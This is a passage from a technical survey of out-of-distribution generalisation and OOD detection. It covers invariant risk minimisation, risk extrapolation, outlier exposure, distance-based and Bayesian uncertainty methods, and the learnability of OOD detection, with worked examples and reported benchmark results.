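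Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which uses information about how correlations vary between groups in the training data. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. This variation suggests that the correlation between cows and grass may change again, whereas the link between a cow's shape and its label should stay the same. ERM pools and shuffles the pictures, which hides the difference between countries.

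IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a label. The same classifier has to be optimal in every training environment $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

This is hard to solve, because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

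$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e \Big( R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

The number $w$ multiplies the model's output. If scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce the risk in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the training objective adds a penalty.

*Risk extrapolation* (REx) compares the environments' risks directly. Its simpler form, V-REx, adds their variance to the objective:

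$$\min_f\ \sum_e R_e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big)$$

Another form of REx, MM-REx, minimises the worst-case weighted sum of the environments' risks, as group DRO does, but allows some weights to be negative. If a model's risk is 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in another, weights of −1 and 2 give 0.3, which extends the trend beyond the higher risk. REx assumes that shifts after deployment go in the same directions as those seen in training but may go further.

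### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues designed a test in which ERM learns the wrong feature. They assigned MNIST digits 0–4 to one class and 5–9 to the other, then reversed 25% of the labels, so shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

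In two training environments, a rule that follows colour has error rates of 20% and 10%, while a rule that follows shape has 25% in both. ERM selects the colour rule because its average error is lower, at 15%. Group DRO, which minimises the worst error across environments, also selects it, because its worst error is 20%. At test, the colour rule is wrong 90% of the time.

V-REx can reverse the preference for colour. If we use error rates as the risks, their variance across the training environments is 0.0025 for colour and zero for shape. The total is $0.3 + 0.0025\beta$ for colour and 0.5 for shape, so shape has the lower total once $\beta$ exceeds 80. The test environment is an extreme case of the extrapolation that REx assumes. Weighting the training environments by 8 and −7 gives colour an error rate of $8\times 20\% - 7\times 10\% = 90\%$, its actual test error, and leaves shape at 25%.

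IRM rejects colour for a related reason. A model that uses only colour should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single confidence level is best in both. A model that uses only shape should be 75% confident in both. IRM can exclude colour in this way only if the loss depends on confidence, as cross-entropy does. With zero-one loss, a colour-only model would do best in both environments by always predicting the label that the colour suggests, so the constraint would not exclude it.

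The experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gave these accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Network that sees no colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Some of these results came from settings tuned on the test environment. The methods are also sensitive to other differences between the training environments. When the frequencies of digits, classes or shades differed too, IRM did not beat random guessing in any of the 340 settings searched at the levels of imbalance reported. V-REx beat random guessing in 2% to 24% of settings.

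REx can penalise the correct rule when environments differ in noise. For example, if 10% of labels are wrong in one environment and 30% in another, the correct rule has unequal risks, which REx penalises. IRM handles such differences better.

Coloured MNIST provides little evidence about inputs outside the support, because digits of every shape occur in both colours during training. The test set changes only how often each combination occurs with each label. The penalties also do not help a network that has memorised the sample. If it fits every training label, including the reversed ones, the risk in each environment is close to zero, and so are the variance and the gradient. IRM and REx had training accuracies between 70% and 73%, so these networks had not memorised the reversed labels.

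### How many environments are enough?

Invariance can help outside the support if it makes the model ignore a feature that later takes a new value. This requires the feature's relation to the label to vary between the training environments. If the corner pixel is red in every photo from every country, "cat" and "cat XOR yellow corner" have the same risk in each environment, so neither IRM nor REx can distinguish them.

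Arjovsky and colleagues have a theorem on when invariance across training environments extends to all environments. As *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarises it, the theorem applies when the representation and the classifier are both linear and the training environments are sufficiently diverse. A similar result for REx, covering linear causal models, assumes three different interventions on each input variable.

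Rosenfeld and co-authors object in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that having too few environments can defeat IRM even in a simple linear setting. The number of environments has to exceed the number of dimensions in which the misleading features vary. A small example shows why. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and suppose two misleading features have the same independent noise in all environments, with averages that depend on the label:

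| Environment | Average of feature 1 | Average of feature 2 | Average of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | $y$ | $2y$ | $3y$ |
| Training B | $2y$ | $y$ | $3y$ |
| Use | $-y$ | $-2y$ | $-3y$ |

Each feature's relation to the label changes between A and B, but the relation of their sum does not. The sum passes the test for invariance and lowers the training risk, so IRM will use it. At deployment, the sum points to the wrong class. A third training environment where both features average $y$ would expose the problem, because the sum would average $2y$ there. No nonzero weighted sum of the two features has the same relation to the label in all three environments.

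With thousands of misleading dimensions, this condition requires thousands of environments, but few datasets have more than a handful. Rosenfeld and co-authors also show that in a non-linear setting, IRM can fail badly unless the test data are similar enough to the training data.

### DomainBed and later comparisons

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used their test suite, DomainBed, to compare ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM, group DRO and a form of mixup, and found that carefully implemented ERM matched methods designed for distribution shift. They held out each source of data in turn, tried 20 settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Their ERM also beat the best previously published averages on four datasets. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.7%, against a previous best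 of 84.5%.

Later tests of V-REx on four of the datasets gave similar results. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on the held-out sources.

| Algorithm | Coloured MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

IRM and REx no longer have an advantage on Coloured MNIST. The figures here average over three choices of held-out environment, but the main reason is probably that the researchers chose each algorithm's settings by keeping the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. When the environment with reversed colours is left out, a model that follows colour scores 85% on those images and one that follows shape scores 75%. The selection step therefore favours a model that follows colour, even if the training objective has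 produced one that ignores it. Validating on one training environment at a time would not help, since a model that follows colour also averages 85% that way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm for unseen domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

The ERM baseline in this comparison also used data augmentation. For the photographic datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images and turned 10% of them grey. This augmentation is vicinal risk minimisation with neighbourhoods chosen by hand, and it assumes that none of these changes affects the label. They did not augment the MNIST datasets, where knowing which changes to make would reveal the solution.

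A more recent comparison by Freni and colleagues suggests that a worst-case objective can help on some real data. They predicted California house prices using 1990 census data, training on 20 counties and testing on five others. The table gives the largest mean squared error among the five test counties.

| Held-out group | Ordinary forest | Maximum risk forest | Group DRO network |
|---|---|---|---|
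| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.351 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.919 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 1.005 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.366 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.768 |

The maximum risk forest beat the ordinary one in four groups, and three of these differences were statistically significant. It also did better in 126 of 200 randomly chosen sets of five counties. The method's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training counties, and a new county may not be one. Group DRO with a neural network did worse than the ordinary forest every time, so the model class mattered at least as much as the objective.

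### Hiding the shift from a detector

IRM and group DRO both need to know which environment each example came from. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, uses only the order in which the data arrived. If conditions drifted during collection, a detector can find the drift in the raw inputs. The method trains a representation in which the detector no longer finds it:

$$\min_{f,\,\Phi}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \ell\big(f(\Phi(x_t)),y_t\big) + \lambda\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T S_t$$

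Here $S_t$ is the capital at time $t$ of an imaginary gambler who bets that the data are not independent draws from one distribution. The detector measures the distance from each new point to its nearest neighbour and ranks it among the distances for earlier points. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and the gambler cannot profit on average. If the inputs drift, the ranks become predictable and the capital grows.

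On a variant of Coloured MNIST, the method did about as well as IRM, which was given the extra information of when the link between colour and label changed. The variant is easier than the original in one respect, because colour alone predicts the label no better than shape does overall. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first half of the data and 60% in the second, an average of 75%.

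One test outside the support used a simulated robot. It learned to put a block in a bowl from 300 demonstrations with three combinations of table and bowl colours, then had to do so with a new combination. Its performance degraded badly with ordinary training but stayed reliable with Majumdar's method. However, the table and bowl colours had varied only in their green and blue values. Majumdar warns that a representation could ignore green and blue but remain sensitive to red, and the detector would still miss the shift. A red table could then make the robot fail. The method is also at risk if the detector is too weak to pick up a shift, or if the useful feature itself drifts, because hiding the drift would discard that feature.

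### Is matching the test distribution always best?

All these objectives are meant to compensate for a difference between training and use. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) proves that, if one-way functions exist, a learner that has to run in a reasonable time can sometimes do better with training data drawn from a different distribution than the one in use. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptographers believe that they exist.

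The proof uses a class of functions on $n$-bit strings, where each function has a secret $n$-bit key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without it, no efficient learner can predict the labels of new random inputs much better than by guessing, even with as many labelled random examples as is practical. But the labels of $n$ special inputs spell out the key.

Suppose $n = 100$ and all $2^{100}$ inputs are equally likely in use. A random training sample will practically never contain a special input, so an efficient learner fails. If the training distribution produces only the 100 special inputs, the learner sees them all after about 520 draws on average. It then has the key and can correctly label every other input, none of which the training distribution can produce.

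The obstacle is computation rather than a lack of information. The class has at most $2^{100}$ members, so its VC dimension is at most 100. The classic bound then implies that a moderate number of random examples would suffice for a learner with unlimited time. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the example depends on some inputs being far more informative than others, and leaves open whether more natural cases exist.

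## Can a model be trained to be unsure where it has no data?

If every training photo has a red corner, no training objective can determine the right label for a photo with a yellow one. A classifier could still avoid a confident mistake on that photo by giving each of its $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. This target is the same whether the true rule is "cat" or "cat XOR yellow corner", so nobody has to choose between the two rules. Many researchers therefore aim for low confidence wherever data are missing, instead of the right label everywhere.

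Training a model to be unsure away from its data still requires an assumption about unseen inputs. Empirical risk depends on the model's confidence only at the training inputs, so it doesn't favour a model that is unsure elsewhere over one that isn't. Someone also has to decide how far an input must be from the training data before the model should become unsure. A model that is sure only of its training examples would make no confident mistakes, but it would be useless for new scans from the hospital that supplied those examples.

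### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave an early version of this aim in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They studied systems that may receive inputs from classes absent from training, and formalised the task as a constrained minimisation problem. The usual objective adds a penalty, the *open space risk*, to the error on known examples. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the model assigns $x$ to a known class and 0 if it rejects $x$. Let $O$ be the open space, meaning all inputs far from any known example, and let $S$ be a large ball that contains both the examples and $O$. The penalty is

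$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx}$$

which is the share of the accepted volume that lies in open space. Suppose the known examples of a class lie between 0 and 1, and $S$ runs from −10 to 10. A rule that accepts everything above 0 accepts 10 units of length, 9 of them in open space, so its penalty is 0.9. A rule that accepts only the interval from 0 to 1 has no penalty. ERM cannot distinguish the two if the training data contain nothing outside the interval.

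Open space risk weights inputs by volume instead of by their probability under the training distribution, so it covers regions outside that distribution's support. But in high dimensions, most of a region's volume lies near its surface. If a rule accepts a 100-dimensional unit cube plus a margin of 0.05 on every side, the penalty depends almost entirely on whether the margin counts as open space. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014), a follow-up by Scheirer, Jain and Boult, describes the penalty as accounting for space beyond reasonable support from the data, but the user has to decide what is reasonable.

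Most later work is called *OOD detection*. As Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, OOD detection and open set recognition have nearly the same goal, which is to classify familiar inputs and detect the rest. They differ mostly in their tests. Open set recognition usually holds back some classes of one dataset, while OOD detection takes its unfamiliar inputs from other datasets. In both cases, the unfamiliar inputs typically show classes that the training distribution could not produce, so they lie outside its support and every available label is wrong.

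### Training on noise

The most direct way to obtain low confidence on unfamiliar inputs is to include some in training. Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become highly confident far from their data, proposed two such methods. CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation) adds a term for noise images $Z$ drawn from a distribution $p_{\text{out}}$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_k \log p_k(Z)\Big]$$

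Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability the network gives class $k$. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is the logarithm of the confidence on noise, which is 0 for a fully confident network and reaches its minimum of $-\log K$ when all classes are equally probable. Half the images in each training step are noise. Hein and colleagues made them by shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast.

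A network may be unsure of the noise images it has seen but confident about images very close to them. ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) therefore searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point of highest confidence, and lowers the confidence there:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_k \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

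The search may change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon = 0.3$, on a scale from 0 to 1. It took 40 steps during training and 200 in the tests, so the test attack was stronger than the training one. The table gives the mean confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
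| Adversarially chosen noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Both methods reached the ideal value of 0.10 on noise, and ACET nearly reached it on adversarial noise. Neither increased the error rate on ordinary test images. The drop in confidence on house numbers is more interesting, because the networks had never trained on them. But confidence barely changed on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs of other classes. A threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 test images would also accept about 71% of CIFAR-100 images after either ordinary training or ACET.

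Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on images structured like the training images. These are also the images a deployed classifier is most likely to receive. Noise images don't resemble natural photographs, so low confidence on them is weak evidence of low confidence on photograph-like images from other classes.

The theorem about ReLU networks also applies to ACET, which moves the region of unjustified confidence farther out but does not remove it. On CIFAR-10, random noise had to be scaled up by a median factor of 45.3 to reach 99.9% confidence, compared with 8.1 without ACET. When the scaled images were clipped to valid pixel values, ACET reduced the share with confidence above 95% from 99.9% to 3.4%. On SVHN, however, half of these images still exceeded 95%.

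### Training on other photographs

*Outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks and co-authors introduced in 2018, replaces noise with a large collection of real images from other sources. It trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

This method is ordinary risk minimisation on a larger training distribution, in which the outliers are labelled "all classes equally likely". The theory of ERM then applies to new outliers from $D_{\text{out}}$, but it gives no guarantee for inputs that neither $P$ nor $D_{\text{out}}$ could produce. How well the method works on those inputs depends on the network's inductive bias and on how closely they resemble the chosen outliers.

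Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from a collection of small natural photographs. Detection improved on most out-of-distribution test sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers.

Outlier exposure also made the classifier worse at its original task. Accuracy fell on ordinary test images, and it fell by more than 10% on shifted images of the same ten classes. Training a network to be unsure about unusual images can also make it unsure about a blurred or stylised cat, which still has a correct label. CEDA and ACET avoided the drop on ordinary test images, probably because their noise looks nothing like a photograph. Outliers similar enough to teach the network about realistic unfamiliar images can also interfere with how it classifies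 unusual images of familiar classes.

### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Another option is to add a "none of these" class and train the network to assign outliers to it. The network can then put an unfamiliar input in that class instead of spreading its probability over wrong labels. But the theorem about ReLU networks doesn't determine which class gets the highest probability far from the data, so the network may still favour one of the original classes there.

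Rashid, Hacker and colleagues proposed a fix in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024). Their method, PreLoad, gives the extra class a logit that grows faster than the others. Let $G(x)$ be the list of features computed just before the final layer. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of these features, while the extra one is a weighted sum of their squares with positive weights:

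$$z_k(x) = w_k\cdot G(x) + b_k, \qquad z_{K+1}(x) = w_{K+1}\cdot G(x)^2 + b_{K+1}$$

They prove that the confidence in an original class can no longer approach 1 as an input is scaled up without limit. For ReLU networks, under a mild condition similar to Hein and colleagues', the extra class eventually gets the highest score in almost every direction. The proof uses the fact that a quadratic function with a positive leading coefficient eventually exceeds any linear one.

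The extra logit may overtake the ordinary ones only far from the training data. Suppose there is one feature, with value $a$, the two ordinary logits are $2a$ and $a$, and the extra logit is $0.1a^2$. At $a = 10$ the logits are 20, 10 and 10, so the network is still 99.99% confident in the first class. The extra logit equals the largest ordinary logit only at $a = 20$. Training on outliers determines the weight on the squared feature, which is 0.1 here, so the guarantee for nearby inputs still depends on the choice of outliers.

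Li and colleagues show how much the choice of examples matters when a network is given an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

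Rashid and colleagues also point out that unbounded confidence does not arise in networks with layer normalisation, which is commonly used in transformers. Layer normalisation rescales the features inside the network to a fixed size, so the logits stay bounded however large the input is. Confidence can still be high, since a logit difference of 10 between two classes gives a confidence of 99.995%.

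### Confidence that fades with distance

Methods based on distance don't need outliers. A *radial basis function* (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between an input and the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^n \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

Hein and colleagues proved that such a network becomes unsure far from its data. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input, and let $\alpha$ be the largest value of $\sum_l|\alpha_{jl}-\alpha_{kl}|$ over all pairs of classes. If

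$$r^2 \ge \frac1\gamma\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

then every class has a probability within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$. The proof is short. No two logits can differ by more than $\alpha e^{-\gamma r^2}$, which tends to zero as $r$ grows, and equal logits give equal probabilities. With ten classes, $\alpha = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, every probability lies between 9% and 11% once the nearest training input is at least 2.64 away.

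*Gaussian processes* apply the same idea to a whole distribution over functions. Before seeing data, the model treats the target's value at each input as a normal random variable with variance 1. Values at nearby inputs are correlated, and a common choice of correlation is

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the *length-scale* $\ell$ determines how quickly the correlation falls. After one noise-free observation at distance $r$, the remaining variance is

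$$1-k^2 = 1-e^{-r^2/\ell^2}$$

The remaining variance is 0 at the observed input, 22% of the original variance at a distance of half a length-scale, 63% at one length-scale and 98% at two. It measures *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and would fall with more data. At a given distance, the formula gives the same variance whether the input lies in an unsampled region of the support or outside the support, although further examples from the same source can fall only inside the support.

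In high dimensions, this model is unsure almost everywhere. Two random points in a 100-dimensional unit cube are about 4.1 apart. With a length-scale of 0.5, one observation removes only about $e^{-67}$ of the variance at that distance, so even a million examples would leave the model almost as unsure about a typical new input as it was before training. A longer length-scale gives the examples more influence but makes the variance less informative. With $\ell = 4.1$, one observation leaves 58% of the variance at an input one standard deviation closer than average, and 67% at an input one standard deviation farther away than average.

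### Distance between learned features

Measuring distance between the features of a trained network avoids much of this problem. Different photographs of cats can have similar features even when their pixels differ greatly. But a network trained to separate the given classes may discard information that doesn't help separate them. In the linear model that ignores $x_2$, a new input with $x_2 = 5$ has the same feature as an otherwise identical training input with $x_2 = 0$, so the distance between their features is zero.

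Li and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then giving it photographs of dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks had not required it to learn how cats differ from dogs. They measured detection by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Scoring inputs by their distance to the nearest class in feature space, adjusted for how widely the features vary in each direction, gave an AUROC of 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

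The *spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process* (SNGP), introduced in 2020, tries to prevent distant inputs from merging. Many networks consist of blocks of the form $h(x) = x + g(x)$. SNGP limits the weights so that $g$ changes by at most $c$ times the distance between two inputs, with $c$ below 1. By the triangle inequality,

$$(1-c)\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \le (1+c)\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

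so no block can map two different inputs to the same point. An approximate Gaussian process then replaces the usual final layer. The protection weakens with depth, however. With ten blocks and $c = 0.5$, the distance between two inputs could still shrink by a factor of about 1,000. Preserving distances more strictly would bring back the difficulties of raw pixels, where two pictures of the same cat can be far apart.

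Rashid and colleagues compared their extra-class method with DDU, a related distance-based method that fits normal distributions to the features of the training images and rejects inputs of low density. The table gives the percentage of OOD inputs that each method accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. The far-away inputs are noise images scaled up 10,000 times. The other columns average six OOD test sets, two of which are noise.

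| Method | CIFAR-10, far away | CIFAR-10, other OOD | CIFAR-100, far away | CIFAR-100, other OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 77.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 11.7 | 100 | 60.2 |
| Simple extra class | 20 | 5.7 | 20 | 27.5 |
| PreLoad | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 25.9 |
| DDU | 0 | 38.0 | 0 | 66.0 |

Outlier exposure helped with ordinary images but failed completely on inputs far from the training data. DDU rejected every far-away input but accepted many images of unfamiliar classes, so a guarantee at infinity is a poor guide to performance near the data. The simple extra class had an average failure rate of 20% over five runs, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is consistent with one run failing completely and four succeeding. No theorem guarantees this method's behaviour far from the data, and its results there depended on the random seed.

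The extra-class methods had an advantage in the comparison because they trained on 300,000 additional images, whereas DDU used none. On CIFAR-100, PreLoad still accepted about a quarter of the OOD inputs.

### Disagreement between models

If consistent hypotheses disagree about an input, a learner could keep several of them and treat their disagreement as a sign of missing data. *Deep ensembles* do this by training a few networks from different random seeds and averaging their probabilities. More formally, a Bayesian method replaces a single setting of the weights $\theta$ with a *posterior*, a distribution over settings that reflects the data and the user's prior beliefs. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction then splits into two parts:

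$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{average within models}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how evenly spread a distribution is. Suppose two networks both give two classes 50% each. The total entropy of their average prediction is 1 bit, and none of it comes from disagreement. If one network gives 90% and 10% while the other gives 10% and 90%, the average is still 50% each, but 0.53 bits of the total now come from disagreement. More data could resolve this disagreement, whereas in the first case the image itself may be ambiguous.

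An ensemble can reveal uncertainty only where its members disagree. Copies of ResNet-50 disagreed far more often on ObjectNet's unusual photographs than on ordinary ones, so disagreement can indicate a shift. In the collage experiment, however, ordinary training learned only the rule that used the handwritten digit. An ensemble of such networks would agree confidently on collages even where the street number, clothing and vehicle all indicated the other class.

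A cheaper method keeps one trained network and computes a posterior only for its final layer. The *Laplace approximation* represents this posterior by a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with a spread that depends on how sharply the loss rises around them. For two classes, let $m$ be the mean difference between the logits at an input and $v$ its variance. The confidence is then approximately

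$$\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Scaling up the features multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ by the same factor, so the fraction levels off. If $m$ equals $\sqrt v$, the confidence approaches 83%. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig used this approach in 2020 to limit the overconfidence of ReLU networks. It keeps confidence below 100% but, as Rashid and colleagues note, does not guarantee the ideal value far from the data.

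The limiting confidence also depends on the amount of training data. If 100 times as many examples reduce $\sqrt v$ tenfold and leave $m$ unchanged, it rises from 83% to more than 99.9999%. Li and colleagues observed a similar effect with a final layer that distinguished aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection worsened towards that of a network with a single set of weights.

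They conclude that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting unfamiliar inputs, since it would vanish with unlimited familiar data even though such inputs would still exist. That conclusion is too strong if the data leave some parameters undetermined. In the linear model where $x_2$ is always zero in the data, the posterior for $w_2$ stays equal to its prior after any number of examples, so the model remains unsure at inputs where $x_2$ is not zero. The argument does apply to a final layer whose weights the familiar data determine completely.

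Even with an exact posterior, the model's confidence on inputs outside the support comes from an assumption, the prior. Red-corner photos never change the relative probability of the rules "cat" and "cat XOR yellow corner". If the prior gives the rules equal weight, the model is 50% confident that a yellow-corner photo of a cat shows a cat, and if it gives the first rule 99%, the model is 99% confident, however many red-corner photos it has trained on.

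### Evidential methods

Evidential networks are meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty with a single model by predicting a distribution over class probabilities. For $K$ classes, the network outputs positive numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The ratios between them give the expected class probabilities, and their sum represents the amount of evidence. A low sum is supposed to signal an unfamiliar input.

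Critics object that the training loss does not reward the network for estimating the amount of evidence accurately. Suppose half the training labels at some input are 0 and half are 1, and the loss is the expected cross-entropy under the predicted distribution. With $\alpha = (1,1)$ the average loss is 1.00, with $(10,10)$ it is 0.72, and with $(100,100)$ it is 0.70. The loss keeps falling towards 0.69 as the predicted evidence increases, whether the input occurred ten times in the training data or ten thousand times.

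Designers usually add a penalty on evidence to stop this, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the strength of the penalty. The loss does not constrain the evidence away from the training inputs. Some versions are trained to give low evidence on outliers, but designers must then again choose which outliers to use.

### Why not model the inputs themselves?

A density model can give unfamiliar inputs higher likelihoods than familiar ones, even though it is trained to learn how probable each input is under the training distribution. In 2018, Nalisnick and co-authors reported that deep density models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. Salehi and colleagues describe the same failure in models that generate an image one pixel at a time.

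This is less surprising when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose each of 100 measurements has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data, but mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 in an unfamiliar source. Under a perfect model of the training data, the log density is on average 37.5 higher for the unfamiliar inputs. They lie closer to the centre, where density is highest. Training examples almost never occur there because the central region has so little volume. Similarly, images with smooth surfaces and little variation can receive higher density than more varied photographs.

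Li and colleagues add that a better density model can be a worse detector. In their one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A wrong model with its mean far to the left treats larger inputs as less familiar and achieves 0.92. Finding the best ranking requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs will come from.

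Density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the input, so stretching a coordinate changes it. The ratio between the densities of unfamiliar and familiar inputs does not change, but familiar data can be used to estimate only one of the two densities. In experiments with real images, larger density models that fitted photographs of faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. The training loss of a modern diffusion model also failed as a detection score.

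### When is detection learnable?

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends the group's 2022 conference paper, examines whether any learner could succeed without data from the unfamiliar distribution. The learner sees only familiar examples, then faces a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in unknown proportions. To succeed, it must approach the lowest error rate in its hypothesis class for every pair of distributions in a stated collection.

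A model generally can't be trained to be unsure on unfamiliar inputs if their distribution overlaps with that of familiar inputs. Suppose both distributions are uniform over the same region. The best rule accepts every input when 10% are unfamiliar and rejects every input when 90% are, but the training data are identical in both cases, so they can't determine which rule to use.

Detection can still be unlearnable when the familiar and unfamiliar inputs have separate supports. Under mild assumptions, Fang and colleagues prove that no hypothesis class with finite VC dimension makes detection learnable when the input space is infinite and the supports can be any two sets that don't overlap. With finitely many inputs and one familiar class, detection is learnable only if the hypothesis class contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. A smaller hypothesis class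 usually makes learning easier, but here it can make detection impossible. The learner must be able to draw the boundary anywhere, because the unfamiliar inputs may occupy any part of the space outside the familiar support.

Results are more encouraging when the possible distributions are limited. If the familiar distribution is one of finitely many candidates and the input space is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each candidate, a single rule comes close to the lowest possible error both on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany that candidate.

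Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) respond in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the theory need not be so pessimistic. They separate *uniform* learnability, where one sample size suffices for all distributions in the collection, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the required sample size may depend on the unknown distribution. Even non-uniform learnability, the weaker goal, requires more than that the familiar and unfamiliar distributions have non-overlapping supports. It is possible if the two supports are always more than a fixed distance $\tau$ apart, and uniform learnability is possible if the familiar support also has a limited diameter.

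Their learner rejects any input that could be unfamiliar under some pair of distributions that fits the sample. With a gap of $\tau$, it accepts inputs within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects all others. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the sample grows.

However, the number of examples needed can be enormous. In a 100-dimensional unit cube, a ball of radius 0.5 fills less than $10^{-69}$ of the volume. If familiar inputs are uniform over the cube and $\tau = 0.5$, the learner needs more than $10^{69}$ examples to accept even half of them. It would need far fewer if familiar inputs lay on a low-dimensional surface. Garov and Chaudhuri also suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. One such property might be a gap in a network's feature space, but the dogs that overlapped with cats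 show that training does not guarantee one.

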